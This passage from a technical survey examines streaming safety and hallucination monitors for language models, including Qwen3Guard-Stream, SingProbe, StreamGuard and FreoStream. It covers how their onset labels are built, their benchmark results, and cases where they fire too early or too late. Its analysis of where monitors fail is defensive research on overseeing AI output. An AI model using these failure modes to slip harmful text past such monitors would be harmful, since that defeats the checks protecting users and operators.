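L_logic = −log(1 − h + h·m).

With h = 0.9, this loss is about 0.09 when m is 0.9 and 1.66 when m is 0.1. The aim is for token scores to reflect how similar responses end.

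The Streaming Content Monitor stops a response once it has judged four tokens harmful. Its three sizes reached a macro F1 of 95.6 to 97.9, compared with 78.6 to 88.8 for the same base models when Li and colleagues trained them on complete responses and ran them on prefixes. On average, the monitor needed only the first 18 per cent of a response's tokens, and it stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10 per cent.

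Whether 18 per cent of the way through a response is early for the monitor to fire depends on where the harmful content begins. The monitor was late if the harm began at 5 per cent, but if it began at 30 per cent, the monitor fired before any harmful content appeared. Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard catches 90.5 per cent of harmful responses within two sentences, and whether that is early also depends on where the harm begins.

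FineHarm's prompts also reveal a lot about whether the responses are harmful. Of its 12,837 harmful responses, all but 160 answered harmful prompts. Based on the dataset's counts, a monitor that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt without reading the response would get a macro F1 of about 78. The Streaming Content Monitor does much better, so it must use the response, but much of its improvement over that baseline could come just from recognizing refusals.

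### Onsets from sampled continuations

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* instead derives its labels from sampled continuations, called rollouts. For each token of an unsafe response, several language models continue the text from that point, and Qwen3Guard's full-text classifier judges each completed text. The token passes this first check if at least 85 per cent of the completed texts are judged unsafe or controversial. The team chose that threshold because it agreed well with human labels in pilot experiments.

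By itself, this check would find predictive commitment with ε = 0.15. It can place the onset too early, because models often continue a harmless opening with something harmful. So the Qwen team added a second check, in which a large language model reads only the prefix and judges whether it is already unsafe, without guessing what follows. The first check might flag "To build a bomb, first you must", but the second should not. The onset is the first token at which both checks flag the prefix.

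Every token after the onset gets the same label as the onset. One of the report's examples is an answer about carbon monoxide poisoning that becomes unsafe in its second sentence and ends with sound advice about ventilation. This scheme labels the advice unsafe too. The scheme suits dangerous instructions but not false claims, because it would also label a later retraction unsafe.

The method looks for an onset only in responses that already have an unsafe or controversial label. Under a policy that covers medical misinformation, "Vaccines cause autism" could be labelled unsafe in a response that goes on to defend the claim and safe in one that attributes it to a retracted paper, although the monitor receives the same three words in both cases. Requiring 85 per cent of rollouts to be unsafe should make such conflicting labels rarer than in FineHarm, but can't eliminate them.

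Monitors also sometimes find no onset. Zibakhsh and colleagues used the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream monitor to find onsets in their training data, and it found none in 11.6 per cent of the responses that the source datasets labelled unsafe.

### Where people put the onset

The Qwen team reports that human annotators often disagreed about the exact token where a response became unsafe, so it asked them to mark the first unsafe sentence instead. The team then removed the responses on which the annotators still disagreed, which left 813. In about 86 per cent of these, the monitor's first alarm fell within the marked sentence.

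*NExT-Guard* reports a less favourable result, based on 300 responses selected because the unsafe part was easy to locate. People marked the tokens with explicitly harmful content, and the researchers compared the first marked token with the point at which each monitor fired. Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and the largest Streaming Content Monitor, both trained on token labels, fired near the start of responses much more often than harmful content appeared there. The points at which the researchers' own monitor fired closely matched where people had marked the start of harmful content.

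That monitor needs no onset labels. It applies a sparse autoencoder, the tool Hanna and Mueller used, to a full-text classifier and selects the features (typically 32) that best separate safe texts from unsafe ones. At each token, it adds up their activations, giving more weight to features that separate the texts better, and fires if the total passes a threshold.

The researchers compared their own method with its rivals using overall distributions of positions. Two distributions can match even if a monitor fires too early in some responses and too late in others, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks. The excess of early alarms is harder to dismiss, because if a monitor fires near the start more often than harm appears there, at least some of its alarms must be premature.

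Both results can be right because the tests score early alarms differently. Suppose a harmful sentence has 30 tokens and the dangerous detail comes at the twentieth. An alarm at the third token is a hit in the Qwen test, but it is 17 tokens early by the NExT-Guard standard.

The timing of the first alarm also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. Zibakhsh and colleagues retested the smallest Qwen monitor on the same 813 responses. When the threshold was set to flag at most 5 per cent of safe validation responses, the monitor's first alarm fell in the marked sentence 77 per cent of the time, and its median delay after the onset was 7 tokens. With a limit of 1 per cent, the figures were 43 per cent and 17 tokens.

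### SingStreamBench

Most unsafe responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the start, so a monitor can score well by reacting to the prompt. The SingProbe team built a benchmark, SingStreamBench, to expose this. They started with prompts and responses from existing safety datasets and kept those whose labels three language models all confirmed. They then used models to write variations. Together, the original pairs and the variations form six tiers.

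| Tier | Prompt | Response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | Ordinary performance |
| 1 | Harmful | Safe refusal | Whether a harmful prompt alone triggers an alarm |
| 2 | Original | Safe prefix with a safe continuation | Whether a safe prefix triggers an alarm |
| 3 | Original | Background or disclaimer, then harmful text | Whether a safe opening delays detection |
| 4 | Background text, then the original | Original harmful text | Whether extra context in the prompt confuses the monitor |
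| 5 | One harmful question among safe ones | Safe text, then harmful text | Both kinds of added context together |

To find the onset, a language model called Kimi-K2.6 read the first sentence of a response, then the first two, and so on until it judged the prefix unsafe. The onset is the start of the last sentence in that prefix. This method avoids labelling words in isolation, and the judgement never depends on later sentences. The full benchmark has 2,428 examples, and people checked a core set of 210.

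The main measure is token-level AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen token from the harmful part of a response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe token. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Response-level AUC compares whole responses, using the highest token score in each. The table shows results for the core set, with FineHarm for comparison. The Qwen monitors count controversial text as unsafe.

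| Monitor | SingStreamBench, response | SingStreamBench, token | FineHarm, token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.967 | 0.890 | 0.954 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 0.962 | 0.868 | 0.955 |
| Probe with equal token weights | 0.968 | 0.918 | 0.947 |
| Probe trained by Anthropic's method | 0.988 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Probe trained by Kelp's method | 0.994 | 0.909 | 0.951 |
| SingProbe | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.955 |

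These monitors score almost the same on FineHarm but differ clearly on SingStreamBench. The Kelp probe is the best at identifying harmful responses but among the weaker ones at locating where the harm begins, so doing well at the first task doesn't guarantee doing well at the second.

All four probes read the activations of the same model, Ling-3.0-flash, and trained on the same data, which has labels for whole responses only. They differ in how training uses those labels. SingProbe's method gives more weight to tokens the probe already scores as risky, so the harmless opening of a harmful response counts for little. In a safe response, nothing later outweighs a similar opening, so training lowers the opening's score. This weighting raised token-level AUC from 0.918 with equal weights to 0.960.

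The comparison with Qwen3Guard is less reliable, because which monitor looks better depends partly on who labelled the test. Zibakhsh and colleagues point out that the same model labelled the benchmark's onsets and SingProbe's training data. In their own tests, which used smaller versions of both monitors, SingProbe had a response-level AUC of 0.986 on SingStreamBench, against 0.945 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On the Qwen team's 813 human-labelled responses, Qwen3Guard-Stream did better, catching 84.7 per cent against SingProbe's 71.8 per cent, with both set to the 5 per cent limit on false alarms.

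### Safe openings and late reversals

Tier 2 comes closest to a test of late reversal. The team took safe openings from its examples, including ones that originally led to harmful text, and had a model continue them safely. A monitor should not raise an alarm during such an opening. An alarm there counts as a mistake in tier 2, but ordinary datasets tend to score it as correct because the harmful ending usually follows.

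But the openings in tier 2 are harmless in themselves, so later words have no harm to cancel. A late reversal needs an opening that looks harmful, as in "Vaccines cause autism. That, at least, was the claim of a 1998 paper, since retracted." The benchmark could not count this text as a safe response, because every sentence-level prefix of a safe response must be safe, and a strict labeller would reject the first sentence. If the text were labelled unsafe, the retraction would count as unsafe too, because it comes after the onset.

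A reversal within one sentence would fit the labelling rules better. Kimi-K2.6 would label "Vaccines cause autism, according to a 1998 paper that was later retracted" only at the full stop. If it labelled the sentence safe, an alarm at "autism" would count as false. However, no tier is designed to include such sentences, and because the AUCs pool all six tiers, a good overall result could hide a poor one on tier 2.

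A seventh tier could contain texts in which the same alarming sentence is followed by either a retraction or an endorsement. Each prefix would need two labels, because a single onset cannot record both whether harmful content is present now and whether the finished text makes the claim.

### What sets off an early alarm

Monitors trained on ordinary safety data seem to base many of their early alarms on the prompt or on keywords rather than on the meaning of the prefix. The most direct evidence comes from Lenin and colleagues, who tested their monitor on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. A monitor that used only the prompt would give both responses the same verdict and get every pair wrong. After its first round of training, their monitor got 13.9 per cent of the pairs right, even though it reached a macro F1 of 72.8 on six standard benchmarks.

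In 97.8 per cent of the unsafe responses in the monitor's training data, the harm began at the first token, so the monitor could classify a response before reading any of it with little loss of accuracy. Lenin and colleagues then wrote 106,043 new responses, pairing each safe response with an unsafe one to the same prompt. About half of the unsafe ones began safely. The team trained a copy of the monitor on these responses and averaged its weights with the original's. The benchmark score rose to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. Some of that gain may be specific to these benchmarks, because they chose what to write partly by studying the monitor's errors on them.

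Even matched pairs can be misleading. In an early version, different models wrote the safe and unsafe responses in each pair. The monitor's accuracy on held-out pairs jumped to 88 per cent, but its benchmark score rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues suspect that the monitor had partly learned to recognize which model wrote each response.

The prompt cannot explain every premature alarm. *NExT-Guard* shows cases in which Qwen3Guard-Stream fired too early even when it received the response without the prompt, which suggests that keywords triggered it. Lenin and colleagues found similar errors in their own monitor, which reacted to "coke" meaning the drink and to "kill the lights". These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

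Monitors also appear to use the structure of the text. Li and colleagues found that conjunctions were more common just before their monitor stopped a response than at the stopping point. In one example, a warning about poaching turns into a guide to it at the word "However". The monitor's tendency to stop at nouns and verbs is weaker evidence, because FineHarm labels only nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful.

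The SingProbe team tested whether a monitor's score on a safe opening is related to whether the continuation is unsafe. They took 500 prompts with safe openings, recorded the score at the end of each opening, and sampled eight continuations from each. A separate classifier judged about 2 per cent of the continuations unsafe when the score was in the lowest range and 43 per cent when it was in the highest. Since the openings contained no harmful text, the score must have reflected something else. It could have reflected the prompt, because a harmful prompt makes a harmful continuation more likely whatever the opening says.

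A second experiment came closer to separating the two. The team took 16 prompts with safe openings that could lead to either safe or unsafe text, and sampled 24 next passages of 64 tokens for each. Dropping the half of the passages with the highest scores cut the share of unsafe continuations from about 76 per cent to 53 per cent. However, some of those passages may already have contained harmful text. A cleaner test would score several safe openings for the same prompt and check whether the ones that lead to harm score higher.

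## Predicting harm from likely continuations

A monitor trained on onset labels should not flag text until harmful content appears. StreamGuard, the monitor that Kavumba and colleagues built, instead scores how harmful the text's likely continuations are, so it can flag the text earlier.

### How StreamGuard learns to forecast

For a prompt x and a prefix y₁, …, y_t, StreamGuard tries to predict

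V(x, y₁, …, y_t) = E[J(x, finished text)].

J is a safety judge's score for the finished text, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The expectation E averages that score over all possible continuations, weighted by their probability.

Kavumba and colleagues estimate that average from 16 rollouts, since it can't be computed exactly. Two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models each continue the prefix four times. A full-text Qwen3Guard classifier then scores the 16 finished responses, and the mean score is the prefix's training target.

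Suppose the judge gives a score of 1 to 12 of the 16 continuations of "To build a bomb, first you must", and 0 to the other four. The target is 12/16, or 0.75, which is above StreamGuard's default threshold of 0.5. Suppose also that the two Llama models produced eight of the harmful continuations, one Qwen model produced three, and the other Qwen model, which often refuses, produced one. If all the rollouts had come from a model that refuses that often, the same words would have scored about 0.25 and fallen below the threshold.

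Sixteen rollouts also give only a rough estimate. If they were independent draws, a score of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.11. Predictive commitment means that nearly all likely continuations lead to harm. Even 16 harmful continuations out of 16 would not establish this, because at 95 per cent confidence up to 17 per cent of continuations could still be harmless. Training the monitor on many prefixes averages out some of this noise.

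The rollouts happen only before training. Sampling 16 full continuations from every prefix of a 500-token answer would take about two million extra tokens, far too many for a live product. StreamGuard, a language model with a small added classifier, learns to predict the averages from the prompt and prefix alone. Its versions took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 9.8 milliseconds to write each token.

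Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for harmful prompts, because every harmful response in their datasets answered a harmful prompt. This saved a lot of computation, but it left out cases in which a harmless question leads to a harmful answer. Lenin and colleagues describe one such case, where an answer to a harmless question about pesticide toxicity turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs later.

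Forecasting should in principle handle late reversals well. With the invented probabilities used earlier for the vaccine sentence, the score would be 0.40 at "autism", too low for an alarm, and would rise to 0.85 if a full stop came next. The monitor would need no special rule to delay an alarm when an attribution is likely to follow. It would also handle irreversible harm correctly, since the score should stay at 1 once the text contains someone's home address.

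### The comparison with Qwen3Guard-Stream

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream on the Qwen team's 813 human-labelled unsafe responses. They counted an alarm as on time if it came before the end of the first unsafe sentence. They measured false alarms on harmless responses from XSTest, a benchmark whose safe examples share much of their vocabulary with harmful requests.

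The table shows the results, in per cent, for the 8-billion-parameter monitors. It also includes versions of StreamGuard trained on targets from other samplers, or on the highest or lowest of the 16 scores instead of the mean.

| Monitor | On time | Missed | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| StreamGuard, four samplers, mean score | 92.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
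| StreamGuard, Llama 3 8B only | 93.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| StreamGuard, Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| StreamGuard, highest score | 95.1 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 82.5 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The standard StreamGuard caught about 24 more of the 813 responses than Qwen3Guard-Stream did, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The advantage was less clear for smaller models. The 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard missed fewer harmful responses than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen monitor but wrongly flagged more harmless ones (6.0 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent). The two monitors also differ in their base models and training data, so forecasting may not explain all of StreamGuard's advantage.

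Changing the model used to sample continuations made a bigger difference than switching from Qwen3Guard-Stream to StreamGuard. The version trained on Llama continuations was on time 8 percentage points more often than the one trained on Qwen continuations. This is evidence against the idea that StreamGuard measures a property of the prefix. Predictive commitment depends on how the model generating the text will continue it, whereas StreamGuard predicts how four other models would have continued it. Its forecast could be too high for a model that nearly always refuses at that point, and too low for one that a user has jailbroken. A developer who monitors only one model could avoid this by sampling continuations from that model.

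The timing test also provides little evidence about harm that begins late. The unsafe sentence comes first in 91 per cent of its examples, leaving only about 73 responses with a later onset. Even in those, the test counts an alarm during the safe opening as on time. A monitor that stopped every response at the first word would be on time in all 813 cases, and only the separate XSTest result would show that it also stops safe responses.

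SingStreamBench has many more examples in which the harm starts late, but a monitor that correctly predicts harm two sentences ahead would score lower on it for firing before the harm starts. A fairer test would take prefixes that the monitor scores at about 0.75, continue each one many times with the model being monitored, and check whether about three-quarters of the continuations are harmful.

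### FreoStream's second opinion

FreoStream, a system by Wang and colleagues, uses forecasts only to let through texts that another monitor has already flagged, whereas StreamGuard can stop a text because of what it predicts.

FreoStream first checks every token with an ordinary streaming monitor. When the monitor flags a token, a second model, built by adding a small trained module to the same monitor, briefly summarizes what will probably come next. The second model then reasons about the prefix and the predicted content together and gives its own verdict. FreoStream blocks the text only if both verdicts are "unsafe". In the "how to overdose" case, the second model can predict that advice on prevention will follow and let the answer continue.

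To train the second model, Wang and colleagues took responses that a larger Qwen3Guard monitor had flagged and cut each one off at the point where the monitor flagged it. GPT-4o predicted the rest from the prefix alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each prediction with the real continuation, and the researchers discarded predictions that matched poorly. GPT-4o then wrote an explanation of the correct verdict for each remaining example.

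The second stage sharply reduced false alarms. On GPT-4o's answers to sensitive but harmless questions, it cut the average rate of wrongful blocks across four benchmarks from 28.7 to 7.2 per cent, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose only from 12.0 to 12.5 per cent. On answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, wrongful blocks fell from 20.9 to 9.4 per cent, again with almost no effect on the share of attacks that succeeded.

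It is less clear how much of this comes from predicting the future, because removing the second stage also removes the reasoning and the second verdict. Wang and colleagues tested a Qwen3Guard classifier of the same size on GPT-4o's finished answers, so it had nothing to predict, and it still wrongly blocked 17.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Since a similar model made that many errors even with the real ending, a predicted ending is unlikely to explain the whole fall to 7.2 per cent. The reasoning probably helped, and so may the training data, which included 2,489 answers to questions from the same benchmark family as one of the four tests.

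A study of AI agents gives another reason to separate these effects. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents predictions of what their next actions would lead to. Some of the safety gains remained even after the researchers corrupted the predictions. Prompting an agent to reconsider may have helped regardless of what was predicted. A similar test of FreoStream would replace its summaries with ones from unrelated texts and check whether false alarms rose.

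FreoStream also takes time to reach a verdict, because the second model can write up to 1,024 tokens first while the main model keeps writing. If the product shows each token immediately, the user may read more harmful text before the block arrives. Wang and colleagues found little increase in total running time, but they did not measure how much text reaches the user before the block.

### Stopping text for what it has not said

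One objection to forecasting is that it penalizes an answer for words it does not contain. An answer that stops at "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no harmful instructions, and the next words could have been "know that I won't help with this". If the user complains, the operator can't point to anything in the answer that broke a rule.

A more technical version of this objection led the Qwen team to add its second check on onset labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* points out that rollouts can make a harmless token look risky. Kavumba and colleagues could reply that predicting harm doesn't mean blaming the latest token. But if the risk comes almost entirely from the prompt, the monitor is rejecting the question, and it would be simpler and more honest to do that before the answer begins.

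Forecasts can also be informative even when they are wrong most of the time. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, the highest-scoring safe openings led to unsafe text 43 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for all 500 openings. A monitor that stopped every opening in the top group would have cut off more harmless continuations than harmful ones. SingProbe was not trained to forecast, so StreamGuard might do better on the same test.

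An operator who stops an answer early cannot see whether it would have become harmful as predicted. To check the predictions, the operator can let the model finish a sample of the stopped answers without showing them to users and count how many become harmful.

Another option is to use the forecast to choose between continuations instead of stopping the answer. The SingProbe paper simulated this with the 16 prompts and safe openings that could lead to either safe or unsafe continuations. Discarding the highest-scoring 90 per cent of the next passages reduced the share of unsafe continuations from about 76 per cent to 22 per cent. The user would get a different answer instead of an incomplete one, but the model would have to write ten passages for every one it kept.

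### A warning and a harmful answer with the same opening

Defenders of forecasting can reply that a monitor waiting for explicit harm can fire only after the model has written some harmful text, and by then the user may have read it. *PGuard* (2026) makes this point about checks on finished responses, and it also applies, on a smaller scale, to monitors that detect the onset of harm.

An answer that begins "Mixing bleach with ammonia gives off a toxic gas" could continue "so never use them together", or it could explain how to fill a room with the gas. If 10 of 16 rollouts take the harmful direction, the score is 0.63, and StreamGuard with a threshold of 0.5 would stop the text here. In the other 6 cases, it would cut off a safety warning.

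In this case the objection is right and the monitor should wait. Stopping here helps only by blocking what comes after the harmful answer and the warning diverge. The user has already read the words the two answers share, and hiding those words would have no benefit because a good warning contains them too. An onset detector that fired a few words later would prevent nearly all of the same harm, because a phrase like "and to fill a room with it" reveals an intention but no method. It would also let every warning through.

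The partial output "Her home address is" could continue with "private" or with the address itself. If the product shows each token immediately, a detector that waits for the harmful text to begin may fire only after the user has read the street and number. A forecast could stop the text in time, and if it were wrong, the user would lose only a polite refusal. Forecasting is therefore justified when the first few words after the possible continuations diverge cause most of the harm.

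Even then, waiting leads to disclosure only if the user sees the text before the monitor has checked it. With SentGuard's one-sentence buffer, the monitor could check whether "private" or an address came next instead of predicting it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a simpler filter that does no forecasting. For a narrow set of rules written in advance, it makes the same release decisions as a filter that buffers the text, but unlike a trained monitor, it can't recognize paraphrases or take context into account.

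Forecasting still has an advantage over such a buffer when harm builds up slowly, as in a dangerous procedure whose early steps each look acceptable. But the monitor then has to predict several sentences ahead, and forecasts may be least reliable that far ahead. Zhao and colleagues found that predictions of an agent's safety became much less reliable as they extended further into the future.

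## When a false claim can be detected as it is written

A monitor can use the topic of an answer to predict that harmful content may follow, but the topic is much less useful for predicting a false claim. "Banting discovered insulin in 1921" is true, but changing the last two digits to 35 makes it false. A monitor needs the whole date and some knowledge of medical history to tell which version is true.

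### The token that makes a claim false

A claim is true or false only once its subject, predicate and any qualifiers have been written. "Banting discovered insulin in" leaves the date open, and "19" could still begin the correct year. If the next token is "35", the claim becomes false. "Vaccines cause autism" becomes false at "autism", because "Vaccines cause" could also have continued truthfully with "sore arms".

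A monitor that flags a claim before the deciding token, the one that makes the claim false, is predicting an error, since the text contains nothing false yet. Flagging the claim at that token is still too early if the text then attributes the claim to someone else. A summary that misleads only by what it leaves out may have no deciding token, since each of its sentences is true.

### Probes for invented names and dates

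In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find hallucinations, which are false or invented details that a model presents as fact. The probes estimate how likely each token is to belong to a false entity, such as a name, date or citation. An entity has clear boundaries in the text, whereas checking a whole claim usually requires waiting for the sentence to end and then rewording it.

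To get labels, the researchers had several models write long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two labels counted as hallucinations. An entity also had to be correct in context, so a real year attached to the wrong event counted as false. In a test with 904 planted errors, this method found 81 per cent of them, but it rejected 16 per cent of the correct entities it checked.

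These labels cover whole entities, even when only one token is wrong. If a model writes "born in 2002" about someone born in 2001, all the tokens get the label "hallucinated", though only "02" is false. The training loss therefore combines two terms:

L = (1 − ω)·Σᵢ wᵢ·BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω·Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s).

Here pᵢ is the probe's score for token i, yᵢ is the token's label and yₛ is the label of entity s. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log p when the label is "hallucinated" and −log(1 − p) when it is not. The weight wᵢ is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere.

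Suppose the probe scores "born", "in", "20" and "02" at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The first term adds up to about 6.3 before weighting, nearly all of it from the first three tokens, so it pushes the probe to flag "born" as well. The second term uses only the highest score and comes to about 0.1, so it barely changes the probe. For a correct entity, the second term is small only if every token scores low. As ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, the weight gradually shifts from the first term to the second.

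The table compares the probes with three measures of uncertainty on text from Llama-3.3-70B. Perplexity is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to its own token, and entropy is how widely it spread its probability over next tokens. Semantic entropy is how much ten sampled continuations differ in meaning. The values are AUCs, so higher is better.

| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
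|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with extra trained weights in the model | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes did well on medical and mathematical datasets without training on them. But at a threshold that wrongly flags 10 per cent of correct entities, the best probe found only 72 per cent of the false ones in long factual answers. An answer with 50 correct entities would trigger about five false alarms, so a monitor that stopped the model at the first alarm would cut off almost all such answers.

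For short answers, the researchers also had the system stop whenever a token scored above 0.5 and replace the answer with a statement such as "I don't know". Per 100 questions, Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, but its right answers also fell, from about 21 to 10.

Entity probes are least suited to detecting false relations between real things, such as "Vaccines cause autism." Obeso and colleagues call this the core limitation of their approach. Their labelling method sometimes marked a longer phrase in such cases, so the probes got some training on them.

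### On the false token or before it

Obeso and colleagues do not report where in an entity the probe's score peaks, but their second loss term should move the peak towards the deciding token. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a consistent earlier result from Orgad and colleagues, whose probes worked much better on the tokens that state the answer.

Entropy peaks at the start of a hallucination. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) studied four older models, using passages that annotators had marked as hallucinated. Entropy separated the first token of these passages from ordinary text with an AUC close to 0.8, but was barely better than chance on later tokens. This is probably because a model inventing a book title, for example, has many options for the first word and far fewer after that. The result varied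 a lot between responses, and the first token is not always where the error occurs. In "born in 2002", the phrase begins with "born", but the error is in the final digits.

Some signal is present before the false token, but it is weaker. For long answers, Obeso and colleagues computed semantic entropy from the text before each entity, which gave an AUC of 0.71. Their linear probe, which also read the entity, reached 0.87. The two methods differ in other ways, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

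In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) probed seven small models on 500 trivia questions before the models began answering. In the two models with the clearest early signal, the AUC was 0.66 and 0.63, and it fell over the next four tokens. The fall was significant in only one of the two models after correction for multiple tests. The models' confidence in their finished answers was a better signal, with an AUC of 0.75 in both.

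An early signal may reflect only how hard the question is, or it could come from errors earlier in the text. In the news articles that *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses, two events that annotators marked as certainly false appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. A probe could therefore score a claim as risky because the claims before it were false.

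### Later probes

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and reports that this raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 on long answers from Qwen2.5-7B. But its AUC and accuracy figures are identical to four decimal places, which suggests a reporting error. The share of hallucinations caught at a 10 per cent false-alarm rate rose only from 69 to 70 per cent.

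SingProbe scores text for hallucination separately from safety, and it learns the hallucination score from labels on whole responses. The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives an average AUC of 0.80 on six sets of existing texts and 0.73 on seven other datasets where the model wrote the answers itself. On those seven, the AUC ranged from 0.49 for a set of difficult reasoning problems to 0.86 for questions about short passages. These tests use the highest token score in each response, so they show whether the probe can pick out responses with errors, but not whether it gives high scores to the false words themselves.

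### Corrections while the model writes

A probe that detects an error may not provide a way to fix it. Roy and colleagues tried shifting each model's activations along the direction their probe had found, but this corrected no wrong answers in any of the seven models. They changed only one layer at one position, so a broader change might work.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead asked the model to reconsider its claim. Their system, built on Google's Gemma-3-12B, uses one probe to find where each checkable detail begins and ends, and another to estimate whether the detail is false. If the second probe flags a detail as false, the model must maintain, retract or correct what it wrote. The researchers trained the model to do this using two more probes to reward good retractions and corrections.

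The full system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Ten percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place, and 13 came from fixing or retracting errors. The other 35 came from the model making fewer errors in the rest of the answer after such a correction, perhaps because it became more cautious. It also made slightly fewer checkable claims, about 59 per answer compared with 64.

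The probes detected 56 per cent of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model fixed 22 per cent, correctly retracted 36 per cent and mishandled the other 42 per cent. It therefore fixed or correctly retracted about a third of all its hallucinations. The same kind of automated grader supplied the training labels and judged the results, so any systematic errors it makes would affect both.

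The second probe fires only after the model has written the whole detail, so the model can reconsider the false words only once they are complete. If the product streams each token immediately, the user sees the error and then the correction. If it buffers about a sentence of output, it could show the user only the corrected version.

Training a detector can also make a model correct itself without being asked. In one example from Obeso and colleagues, a model whose weights they had adjusted for detection named the wrong referee for a match, then immediately added that it could not confirm the name.

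### Errors in long reasoning

In a reasoning trace, a monitor has to check both whether the latest step is wrong and whether the reasoning so far still depends on an error. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for each check. They treated each sentence as a step and had Claude 4.5 label thousands of traces from three models.

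The step probe's AUC was 0.87 to 0.93, depending on the model. On the Llama model, it fell from about 0.89 in the first third of a trace to 0.82 in the last third. The researchers suggest that new errors become harder to detect as the context grows.

The other probe's score at the end of a trace applies to the reasoning as a whole. These final scores had AUCs of 0.73 for Llama, 0.81 for Qwen and 0.92 for DeepSeek. The probe classified 78 per cent of Llama's traces correctly, but about 73 per cent of those traces ended in a hallucinated answer, so a monitor that always predicted an error would have been right nearly as often.

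This probe was also slow to respond to corrections. In one example, the step score dropped as soon as the model corrected its mistake, but the score for the reasoning so far stayed high until several more correct steps had followed. Training may partly explain this, because the loss includes a penalty when the second score is below the step score but no matching penalty when it is above. A monitor that relied on the score for the reasoning so far could stop a trace just after the model corrected its error.

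### False claims that the text only mentions

A hallucination probe should flag false claims that the text asserts, not ones it only mentions. The table shows that a sentence can contain a false date without asserting anything false, and that a false assertion can contain a true date.

| Sentence | Wrong date for the discovery? | Asserts something false? |
|---|---|---|
| "Banting discovered insulin in 1935." | Yes | Yes |
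| "According to this leaflet, Banting discovered insulin in 1935." | Yes | No, if the leaflet gives that date |
| "Banting did not discover insulin in 1935." | Yes | No |
| "If Banting had discovered insulin in 1935, he could not have won a Nobel Prize for it in 1923." | Yes | No |
| "Banting did not discover insulin in 1921." | No | Yes |

No published study appears to have run a hallucination probe on sets of sentences like these to see whether it responds to false propositions or only to false assertions. *Mycelium* (2026), a survey of hallucination detection, sorts the field by the size of the unit checked, the source of the evidence and the type of error. None of these criteria distinguishes text that asserts a claim from text that only reports it.

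The closest evidence on attribution comes from a detector for errors in scientific peer reviews. *HalluPeer* (2026) ran the detector on 13,803 human-written reviews and checked 200 of the flagged reviews. Some were false alarms in which the reviewer had only quoted an exaggerated or unsupported claim from the paper under review.

Truth probes, which learn to separate true statements from false ones, have had trouble with negation. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes work in which early probes failed on negated statements, even when their training data included some. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a later finding that helps explain this. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes up truth with whether the sentence contains a negation, and training on both kinds separates the two. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses more varied negations,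 such as "Water contains no hydrogen atoms", so that a probe cannot rely on the word "not".

Role-play is a little like a hypothetical, since the model writes as someone else. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines models that play people from earlier eras. One probe separated an era's false beliefs from other false statements, using a direction in the activations almost unrelated to the one for truth. Models may therefore represent who would accept a claim separately from whether it is true, and a monitor for false assertions would need that information.

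Better labels would help too. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on probes for deception, labels an accurate report of what someone claimed as truthful even if the claim was false. Obeso and colleagues' instructions to Claude also require each entity to be right in its context, so Claude should accept "1935" in the third sentence of the table. But their prompts for long answers asked for as many specific details as possible, which probably produced mostly plain assertions. Their probes would then have had few chances to learn the difference between asserting a claim and reporting it.

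Researchers could use the table as a test by comparing each sentence with a copy that swaps 1935 and 1921. A probe for false assertions should score the wrong date higher in the plain sentence and the right date higher in the negated one. An attribution at the end of the sentence would still come too late to affect any such probe's score for the date.

### Confident and wrong

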